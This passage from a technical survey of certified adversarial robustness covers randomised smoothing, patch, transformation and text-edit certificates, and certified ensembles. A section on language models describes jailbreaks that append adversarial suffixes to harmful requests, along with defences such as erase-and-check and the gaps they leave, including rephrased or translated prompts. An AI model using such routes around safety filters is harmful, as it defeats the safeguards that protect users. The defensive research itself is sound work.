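Several groups proposed voting under noise as a defence without proving that it worked. Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) supplied a proof based on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a randomised calculation. They applied this limit to pixels instead of records and trained the first ImageNet classifier with a certificate. A second group then proved a stronger guarantee using information theory. Both guarantees understated the radius within which the vote's winner cannot change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can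 justify.

### From vote share to radius

Suppose f assigns the noisy copies of x to class A with probability pA, and to the runner-up with probability pB. The theorem states that g predicts A for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

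The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, and the prediction stays the same if A still gets more than half the votes there. All we know about f is pA, A's share of the votes around x, so we consider the worst base classifier with that share. This classifier answers B on a fraction 1 − pA of the noisy copies of x, and its B region covers the points that noise around x + δ reaches much more often than noise around x does.

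How much more often depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst classifier therefore answers B everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For A's share around x to equal pA, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA). Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves A with a share of

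Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A's minimum share of the votes stays above one half when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With two classes, pB = 1 − pA, and the general formula gives the same radius. With more classes, the same argument shows how far A's share can fall and how far the runner-up's can rise, and R is the distance at which these two limits meet.

If σ is 0.5 and pA is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 90.8% of the votes, and one of length 1 leaves it with at least 62.8%.

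Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified without more information about f. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed version changes its prediction. A particular network may well be robust beyond its certified radius, because its decision boundary is unlikely to be the worst possible one. For a linear base classifier, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and R equals the distance to the boundary.

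### Smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

The same result follows from a limit on slope. Two other groups showed in 2019 that if p(x) is a class's share of the votes around x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. Multiplying by σ gives each class a score, σΦ⁻¹(p), with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A perturbation of length ε lowers the top score by at most ε and raises the runner-up's by at most ε, so the prediction holds while ε is less than half the margin between them at x, which is the radius in the theorem.

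For a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, because the Lipschitz bound applies to all the scores jointly. Smoothing bounds each score separately, so the divisor is 2.

Converting vote shares into these scores makes the certificate larger because it accounts for how slowly shares change near 0 or 1. The slope of the share is at most 0.4/σ, and it reaches this maximum only near a share of one half. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, assuming the maximum slope throughout would give a radius of only 0.61.

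### Estimating the votes

No one can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the class with the most votes.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on pA that is valid with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure rate, usually 0.001.
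4. If the lower bound is above a half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample is necessary because a class may win the first one partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share. The procedure uses 1 − pA as an upper bound on pB instead of estimating pB, since the other classes together have at most that share of the votes.

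If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound is about 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.16. If the second sample had only 100 copies and 99 of them agreed, the lower bound would be 0.911 and the radius 0.67, although the observed share is almost the same.

Sampling also limits the certified radius, even when every vote agrees. The lower bound is then α^(1/n) for n samples. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, this is 0.999931, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 1.9 when σ is 0.5, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. This limit rises very slowly with the number of samples, from 3.20σ with 10,000 to 4.35σ with a million.

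### What the failure probability covers

With probability at least 1 − α over the noise drawn in one run, the procedure either abstains or returns a class that g predicts everywhere within the stated radius. A certificate can be false only if the estimated lower bound on pA is too high. If the bound is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes g's prediction. An α of 0.001 therefore means that among 10,000 certified pictures, at most about ten certificates are false on average, not that one attack in a thousand succeeds.

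The guarantee doesn't say that the predicted class is correct. It also assumes exact arithmetic, and floating-point errors can invalidate it.

The certificate applies to g, whose prediction depends on exact probabilities, but a deployed system has to estimate that prediction from a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues give a separate prediction procedure that abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. Its probability of returning a class other than g's is at most α. An attacker can still cause abstentions within the certified radius. In the example with a radius of 1.16, a perturbation of length 1.1 might leave the right class with only 55% of the votes, which a test on 100 votes usually can't distinguish from a tie. On unattacked ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000.

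Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses and that reducing it takes many more samples. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use. Their claim about samples is weaker, because lowering the failure rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius in the example only from 1.16 to 1.15. The largest certifiable radius, reached when all votes agree, falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of samples restores it.

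### Better base classifiers

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images well. Ordinary networks don't, because they weren't trained on them. Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. therefore trained their base classifiers on images with added noise. On ImageNet, Lecuyer et al. certified 16% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5. Cohen et al. used a ResNet-50 and certified 49% at that radius and 37% at a radius of 1.

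Later methods trained more directly for certification. SmoothAdv, from 2019, finds adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier and trains the base classifier on them, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56%. MACER, from 2020, trains the network to enlarge the certified radius and reached 57% at radius 0.5 and 43% at radius 1. Smoothing an ensemble of networks gave similar results.

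Denoised smoothing removes the need to train the classifier on noise. It places a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the original picture, in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as f, so the theorem applies however good or bad the denoiser is. The first version, from 2020, certified only 33% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 1, because its denoisers were poor.

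Image-generating diffusion models supplied much better denoisers. During training, such a model receives pictures of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and learns to recover x for every value of a. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model with no further training. For each vote, their method has four steps:

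1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. Multiply the result by √a, with a = 1/(1 + σ²), so that signal and noise have the proportions that the diffusion model expects.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the original picture.
4. Classify that estimate with an ordinary network.

If σ is 1 on the diffusion model's scale, a is 0.5. That scale runs from −1 to 1, so a radius calculated on it must be halved before it can be compared with results for pixel values between 0 and 1.

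A diffusion model normally generates a picture in hundreds of small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little back. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on pictures denoised in a single step than in many. They suggest that the result of the first step already contains all the available information about the picture, and that the noise added in later steps can only destroy some of it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which tests a method with several steps on 250 ImageNet pictures, also reports that extra steps add variance.

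On ImageNet, this method certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1. Part of the gain over earlier smoothed networks comes from data and scale, since the classifier has 305 million parameters and was trained on more data. The gain disappears at larger radii. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, a smoothed ensemble certified 39.8% of images at radius 1.5, compared with 38.1% for this method, and 23.4% compared with 13.1% at radius 3.

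Denoising errors may explain some of that decline. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised picture equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. More noise therefore moves the classifier's input further from the clean pictures it was trained on, which they confirmed with measurements on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Their remedy resembles adversarial training. For each training picture, they search for noise that the denoiser handles badly enough to mislead the classifier, then train the classifier on the result. They claim the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

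### Choosing the noise level

More noise allows a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also removes detail that f needs. Of the noise levels Cohen and colleagues tried on ImageNet, σ = 0.25 certified the most pictures at radius 0.5, and the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unattacked pictures. For a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, which lowered unattacked accuracy to 44%, and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%. The limit of 3.81σ causes part of this trade-off, since no picture can have a certified radius above 0.95 when σ = 0.25.

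The best σ varies widely from one image to another, but choosing it separately for each input can invalidate the proof. The theorem assumes that the noise around x and around x + δ has the same σ, and a perturbation could change a σ that depends on the input.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ may vary between inputs as long as it is constant throughout the certified region. In their method, one smoothed network predicts the best σ for the image from a short list, and its certificate gives a radius within which that choice can't change. A second smoothed network classifies the image using the chosen σ and gives a second radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each stage gets half the permitted failure rate. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing. They report ImageNet gains over earlier work of 8.6% at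 radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.

Noise also affects some classes more than others. Suppose the input is a single number, class A covers the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and class B covers everything else. After smoothing with σ = 0.5, A's region shrinks slightly, to between −0.47 and 0.47. With σ = 0.7, it shrinks to between −0.24 and 0.24. Above σ = 0.74, it disappears and every input is classified as B, because even at 0 more than half of the noisy copies fall outside A's original range.

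*Trust, But Verify*, a survey of randomised smoothing by Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), describes work by Mohapatra and colleagues that proves that this kind of shrinkage occurs and finds the resulting differences in accuracy between classes on real data. Training the base classifier on noisy pictures does not remove the problem. A single figure for certified accuracy can therefore hide large losses in a few classes.

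### Smoothing beside Lipschitz networks

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each method uses the noise level or network that works best at each radius, so a method's accuracy on unattacked images can differ between the two radii.

| Method (ImageNet, L2) | Certified, radius 0.5 | Unattacked | Certified, radius 1 | Unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 16.0% | 33.0% | – | – |
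| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 67% | 37% | 57% |
| MACER | 57% | 68% | 43% | 64% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 33% | 60% | 14% | 38% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 82.8% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | – | – | 22.4% | 41.0% |

At radius 1, diffusion denoising certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz network. Hedayatnia and colleagues and Sun and colleagues claim gains that would increase this lead. The comparison is uneven because Carlini and colleagues used models trained on extra data, while LipNeXt was trained without it. But the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues smoothed in 2019 had no extra data either, and it certified 37% of images, well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. The 37% was measured on 500 images, so its standard error is about two percentage points, far less than the difference.

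Smoothing also certifies more images than Lipschitz networks do at the small radius that designers of Lipschitz networks usually target. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) certifies 56.08% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14 with a smoothed ResNet-50, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, MACER certifies 59% at radius 0.5, and the best Lipschitz network certifies 49.0% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

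Smoothing probably does better because it places no restriction on the base classifier and uses the noise to limit the smoothed classifier's slope. A Lipschitz certificate, however, needs no sampling. Brau and colleagues regard smoothing's computation and probabilistic guarantee as serious obstacles to using it in practice.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies on a graphics processor of the time, and 0.15 seconds to predict without a certificate using 100 copies. Diffusion denoising makes each copy take longer to process. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 copies per second on a faster processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes per picture and the full test set takes about two weeks. On ImageNet, they used only 10,000 copies per picture and tested 1,000 pictures. Hu and colleagues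 point out that most evaluations of smoothing test no more than 1,000 pictures.

Adapting the number of votes to each image can save computation. Kumari and colleagues describe a method that first draws a small sample, then estimates how much the certified radius would shrink with each further reduction in sampling.

ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, saves much more computation by weakening the guarantee. It first runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures to find the ones that don't get a certificate. It then sets a confidence threshold that the network rarely exceeds on noisy copies of those pictures. For each new picture, it draws one noisy copy and accepts the prediction if the network's confidence is above the threshold.

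This approval takes one pass through the network, compared with 1,950 for the smoothing certificate in the same experiments. Choosing the class still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51.

| Smoothed ResNet-50 (ImageNet, σ = 0.5) | Certified accuracy, smoothing | Accuracy with ProxC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| Radius 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% |
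| Radius 0.5 | 47.62% | 28.04% |
| Radius 0.75 | 41.12% | – |

The two columns rest on different guarantees. Smoothing has a failure rate of at most 0.001 for each input. ProxC guarantees that, on average over future inputs, it will approve a prediction changed by an attack in at most 5% of cases. In the experiment at radius 0.14, the rate was 2.29%. The rate can be higher for a particular class, and the guarantee holds only if the pictures, before any attack, resemble those used to set the threshold. An approval from ProxC is therefore not a proof for an individual input. ProxC might suit a company that screens large numbers of pictures and can tolerate a few errors.

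ProxC can also run the full certificate on every picture it rejects. It then approves about as many pictures as smoothing alone, but the average number of passes falls only by a factor of about 2.4, to 829.

### Why the radius shrinks in L∞

Gaussian noise gives a certificate in L2. Changing all d input values by r moves the input an L2 distance of r√d, so the L2 radius must be at least r√d to cover an L∞ budget of r. An L2 radius of 1 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only 1/√d. That is about 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255, less than one brightness step, for an ImageNet picture.

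On CIFAR-10, smoothing remains competitive at a small L∞ budget. Certifying a budget of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of 0.43, and Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% of pictures at radius 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier. This is close to the 66.04% of the best network certified with output bounds, though the smoothing result again relies on extra data. The usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and their certified accuracy has already fallen to 35.5% at radius 1.

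For ImageNet, covering the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 requires a certified L2 radius of 6.09. Even if all 100,000 sampled votes agreed, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem, according to several theorems that Kumari and colleagues summarise. Blum and colleagues proved that, for a given lead in the vote, certifying an L∞ radius of r requires noise with a standard deviation of the order of r√d in 99% of the pixels, whatever the distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that for a broad family of distributions, including Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, the certified radius in an Lp norm with p above 2 shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d in L∞. Yang and colleagues found a limit of the same form for any method that uses only the vote shares.

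These theorems matter less if σ can grow with the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 turns each original pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over the block reduces the noise by a factor of four. A network could then tolerate four times the σ, and the L2 radius would be four times as large, which exactly offsets the larger d and leaves the L∞ radius unchanged. But if the extra pixels contain new detail that the network needs, averaging destroys it.

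Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the limits also come from relying on one vote share and ignoring the shape of the decision boundary. They argue that votes under several kinds of noise could give a certificate as close as desired to the best possible one. Double sampling randomised smoothing adds a second vote under truncated noise. Its designers prove that, under certain conditions, the L2 radius can grow with √d, which would stop the L∞ radius from shrinking as d grows. As of 2023, Kumari and colleagues considered this method the only major advance on the problem.

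## Certificates for patches, image transformations and text edits

The certificates described so far cover every input within a given L2 or L∞ distance. Neither distance is a good measure of the change made by a sticker on a road sign, a tilted camera or a typing error. A certificate can instead cover any exactly defined set of changes. If S(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can make from x, the certificate proves that the classifier gives every member of S(x) the same class as x. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance between inputs, and note that one has to decide what counts as a small change before proving anything about it.

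### Patches: counting the views an attacker can touch

In a patch attack, the attacker can change all the pixels in one small square to any colours and place the square anywhere in the image. A printed sticker is a physical version of this attack. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 5 by 5 patch covers 75 values, and changing them all from black to white gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8.7, about 17 times the usual limit. But the attacker can't change the other 999 pixels.

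Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use this restriction to certify a vote. Their network classifies views of the image that each show a strip of s adjacent columns and hide the rest, with one view for each starting column. Strips that run off the right edge continue from the left. The prediction is the class with the most votes.

A patch m pixels wide overlaps k = m + s − 1 of these strips. The other strips contain no altered pixels, so their votes stay the same. At worst, the attacker moves k votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2k. The patch therefore cannot change the prediction if the lead is more than 2k votes.

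A CIFAR-10 image has 32 columns. With strips 4 columns wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, k is 8, so the lead must exceed 16. If 25 views are classified as "cat" and 7 as "dog", the attacker can narrow the count to 17 to 15, and "cat" still wins. If the count starts at 24 to 8, the attacker can force a tie.

An earlier method showed the network a random selection of single pixels, which protects against changes to scattered pixels but is inefficient against a patch. In an 8 by 8 pixel image with a 3 by 3 patch, four random pixels include an altered one 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch 25% of the time. There are also few enough strips for the classifier to count every vote instead of sampling, so the proof is exact and has no failure probability. Levine and Feizi call this derandomised smoothing.

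On CIFAR-10, their method certified 57.58% of pictures against a 5 by 5 pixel patch and classified 83.82% correctly without an attack. The only earlier patch certificate, which used interval bounds, certified 30.3% and classified 47.8% correctly. On ImageNet, with a 42 by 42 pixel patch, their method certified only 13.9% and classified 44.6% correctly without an attack, because a narrow strip often doesn't show enough to tell 1,000 classes apart. Later work replaced the network with a vision transformer. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that this gave much better certified accuracy with less computation.

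### PatchCleanser: agreement under every pair of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide a small part of the picture and show the network the rest. They choose a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The difficulty is to work out which one. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
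2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every second mask on top of it. If all these predictions agree with the first one, return that class.
3. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority class.

The certificate requires the network to classify the unattacked picture correctly under every pair of masks, but it doesn't require a vote lead. If the network does this and an attacker then adds a patch, some mask covers the patch and restores the right answer, so the first round can't agree on a wrong class. A wrong minority prediction fails the second round because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right class. If the right class is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the second round because every second mask then gives the right class too.

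Using fewer masks means making each one larger, so that no patch can fit in the gap between two of them. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, about 2% of the picture, the formula in *PatchCleanser* gives 36 masks of 64 by 64. Classifying an unattacked picture usually takes 36 runs of the network or a few more. Certification has to check all 666 distinct combinations of one or two masks, and classifying an attacked picture can take nearly as many runs.

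PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so it benefits from strong existing ones. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% accuracy without an attack and 62.1% certified accuracy. The best earlier certified patch defences classified only about 55% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, calls PatchCleanser the best certified defence for images with one label. The main proof covers one square patch no larger than the defender's estimate, so it doesn't hold for even a slightly larger patch. Xiang and colleagues also analyse other shapes and pairs of patches.

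### Lighting, rotation and scaling

Rotating a picture of a car by 10° changes most of its pixel values, but the picture still shows a car. An attacker who changes the brightness of an ImageNet picture chooses only one number, the size of the shift. Yet adding 0.4 to all 150,528 values moves the picture an L2 distance of 155, whereas smoothing with pixel noise certifies radii of around 1.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to the parameter of an image transformation, such as the size of a brightness shift. For brightness, the classifier takes a vote over copies of the picture with random brightness shifts. If the attacker shifts the brightness by α and the classifier then adds a random shift β, the total shift is α + β. The attack therefore only moves the centre of a one-dimensional normal distribution, and the theorem for Gaussian noise applies with |α|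 in place of the L2 norm. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and 99% of the copies get the same class, the prediction stays the same for every shift below about 0.70, however many pixels the picture has.

Gaussian blur also adds up, since two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur. Rotation does not. A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on the grid, so the software interpolates, mixing the colours of neighbouring pixels. Rotating by 15° twice interpolates twice and gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30° once. A vote over random angles would therefore give no valid proof. *TSS* uses pixel noise instead:

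1. Rotate the picture to many angles spaced evenly across the permitted range.
2. Certify each rotated picture with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, and take the smallest L2 radius, R.
3. Prove that every other permitted rotation lies within a distance M of one of these pictures. If M is less than R, the whole range is certified.

However many angles are measured, the distance might peak between them, so Li, Rimanic and colleagues derive a limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. To bound M, they measure the squared distance at finely spaced angles and add the most it could rise in between. For CIFAR-10 they used 556 rotated pictures and 200 finer points in each gap. The finer points are used only to measure distances, so the smoothed classifier has to process 556 pictures instead of about 111,000. They handle scaling the same way.

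The table gives results on 500 ImageNet images. Each certificate has a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Without an attack, the undefended network classified 74.4% of the images correctly.

| Permitted change (ImageNet) | Certified, *TSS* | *TSS* under adaptive attack | Undefended under the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
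| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, contrast and blur, the defence greatly improves robustness, and the certificate proves most of that robustness. For rotation, the defended network is less than one point more accurate under attack than the undefended one, and for scaling on ImageNet it is 13 points less accurate, probably because the pixel noise makes the images harder to classify. The certificate is still of some use to a user who needs a proof.

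These sets are also narrow. *TSS* certifies 26.6% of ImageNet pictures against rotation of ±30°, brightness shifts of ±20% and an L2 perturbation of 0.05 together. The L2 perturbation covers an attacker who doesn't follow the formula exactly, but it amounts to changing one colour value by 13 brightness steps, which leaves almost no room for a change of viewpoint or a shadow.

### Text: certificates in character edits

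The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For example, turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit. Interval bounds can't handle insertions and deletions directly, because they change the length of the input. Earlier deterministic certificates mostly covered only replacements, often from a fixed list of synonyms.

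*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a Lipschitz certificate measured in edits. If one edit can change the margin between two classes by at most G, the prediction is safe for margin/G edits, rounded down. With a margin of 1.0 and G = 0.4, that is two edits.

Their method, LipsLev, calculates G layer by layer. The network turns each character into a vector, so an insertion or deletion changes the sequence by the length of one vector, and a replacement changes it by the distance between two. A convolutional layer then slides a window over the text. Each character appears in several windows, so the layer's constant is the sum of the norms of its weights at each position in the window. Multiplying the layers' constants gives G, and training divides each layer by its constant to keep G at or below 1.

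On AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, the network classified 74.80% of texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked the one-edit result by trying every variant of each text, up to 85,686 for one text, and found a true robust accuracy of 62.07%. LipsLev therefore failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts, but it took about 0.01 seconds per text, while the exhaustive check took 29. At two edits there are too many variants to try. The best attack left 46.47% of texts correctly classified, far above the certified figure.

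Longer texts were easier to certify, which makes sense because one character matters less in them. A network for detecting fake news reached 75.33% certified accuracy at two edits, while one for SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, reached only 1.83%. Limiting G also reduces ordinary accuracy, which fell from 87.2% to 66.6% in a separate test on SST-2. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7% on that test.

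All these networks have a single convolutional layer. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsLev under the heading of language models, but the method does not extend to the transformers that such models use. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as explained earlier. Transformers also take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, and there is no known limit on how much one edited character can change the tokens.

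### Erase-and-check for prompts

Attackers also jailbreak language models by altering prompts so that the model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse. One automated attack appends a string of nonsense tokens to the request. This suffix can be conspicuous and longer than the request, so certificates for a few edits are little use against it.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe before the language model answers. The method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the full prompt, then erases up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the versions is the original request,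 so erase-and-check is certain to flag the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unattacked harmful prompts. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this was 92% on the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. A smaller network, DistilBERT, fine-tuned on the task, detected all 120 prompts kept for testing, but without erasing, a 20-token suffix made it miss all of them. The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, so false alarms have to be measured separately. With up to 20 erased tokens, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts as safe.

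Computation grows quickly if the attacker can put the added tokens anywhere other than the end. For a 30-token prompt in which up to 6 tokens may be the attacker's, the filter runs 7 times if those tokens are all at the end, 166 times if they form one block anywhere, and 768,212 times if they can be scattered. With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for 6 scattered tokens, compared with 0.32 seconds for two.

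With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and this certificate covers all of them. But every covered prompt still contains the original request, word for word and in order. The certificate does not cover prompts that rephrase the request or translate it into another language, because erasing tokens from them no longer recovers a prompt that the filter is known to flag.

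### Smoothing for language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates for language models mostly adapt randomised smoothing. SmoothLLM, an early example, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that an attack fails with at least a stated probability once k characters have changed, and supports this weaker assumption with data from two known attacks. The resulting bound is more realistic. Unlike the certificates for patches and edits, however, it depends on how attacks behave, and a new attack might behave differently.

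*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) is closer to derandomised smoothing. It hides random tokens in the prompt from the model, so that many samples contain few or none of the attacker's tokens. It always keeps the tokens that give the prompt its structure, because the model fails without them, so this argument offers no protection if the attacker can change those tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also claims a guaranteed probability of stopping a jailbreak, and reports that its defence works against both established and adaptive attacks.

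*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a detector of harmful prompts, as erase-and-check does, to work around the difficulty of certifying the text that a model generates. It draws a million noisy samples for each AdvBench prompt, ten times the usual number for an image. It needs that many because the detector flags a prompt when even a very small share of the samples look harmful, and a slight error in estimating that share can reduce the certified radius by several steps. The paper calls its bound "still weak". It also shows that no better bound can come from that share alone, so a stronger certificate would have to use more information about the model.

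## Ensembles that carry a certificate

The ensembles described earlier had no proof of robustness, and adaptive attacks defeated most of them. A certificate for an ensemble has to cover the combined prediction. The certifier can either treat the whole ensemble as one large network or certify each member separately and combine the results by a rule.

Certifying each member separately can miss robustness that the ensemble has. Suppose one member gives the wrong class only when an attacker shifts the input to the right, and another only when the attacker shifts it to the left. Neither member can be certified, but no single shift fools both. A careless rule for combining certificates can also certify an ensemble that an attacker can fool, even when every member's own certificate is valid.

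### Verifying the members together

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) compares three ways of combining members: unanimity, majority and averaging. A unanimous ensemble rejects the input unless all members agree. It counts as robust if no permitted change to the input makes every member choose the same wrong class, so an attacker may still cause a rejection. Certifying one member is enough to prove this kind of robustness. Proving it for a majority vote requires certifying more than half the members, and this test was almost useless for large ensembles.

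Averaging the members' scores only adds a linear layer to the end of the network, so an existing verifier can bound the average directly. If the verifier proves that the average favours the right class over class u on every permitted input, then on each of those inputs at least one member does too, so the members can't all choose u.

On MNIST, Jonas and Evans certified 72.7% of test images with one robust network, 78.1% with an average of two and 85.6% with an ensemble of ten. They trained the members to resist different attacks. One member, which specialised in even digits, certified 77.5% of even digits but only 38.0% of all digits.

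A plain average can still be less robust than its best member. Suppose two linear members both have a margin of 1, and their absolute weights sum to 2 and 10. They are then robust to L∞ perturbations of up to 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. If their weights have the same signs, the absolute weights of the average sum to 6, so the average is robust only up to 0.167. But if the second member's weights are exactly −5 times the first's, giving the first member a five-sixths share of the average makes the combined weights zero, and no perturbation changes the decision. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) applies this idea to the linear bounds of deep networks, and chooses the members' shares so that the bounds' weights cancel as much as possible.

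### Averaging inside randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier, so it can certify an ensemble without a new theorem. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) average the class scores of several networks on each noisy copy of a picture. The class with the highest average gets that copy's vote. The networks can be identical except for the random seed used in training.

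Averaging helps because the members respond differently to the same noise. Suppose there are two classes, and each member's margin under noise has mean μ and standard deviation s. Averaging k members leaves the mean at μ but multiplies the variance by

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between two members' responses. The margin then falls below zero less often, so the top class wins more of the votes. If the margin follows a normal distribution, a single member has a vote share of Φ(μ/s) and a certified radius of σμ/s.

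The table works this out for μ = 1, s = 1, σ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.5, leaving out sampling error.

| Members | Variance of the margin | Top class's vote share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 89.0% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 91.1% | 0.67 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 92.1% | 0.71 |

The radius grows by a factor of √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ζ)). This is the earlier formula for linear members, with the correlation ζ in place of cosine similarity. For linear members, the correlation between their responses to Gaussian noise equals the cosine similarity of their gradients.

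Averaging lowers the right class's share if the mean margin is negative. With a mean of −1, the share falls from 15.9% with one member to 8.9% with ten.

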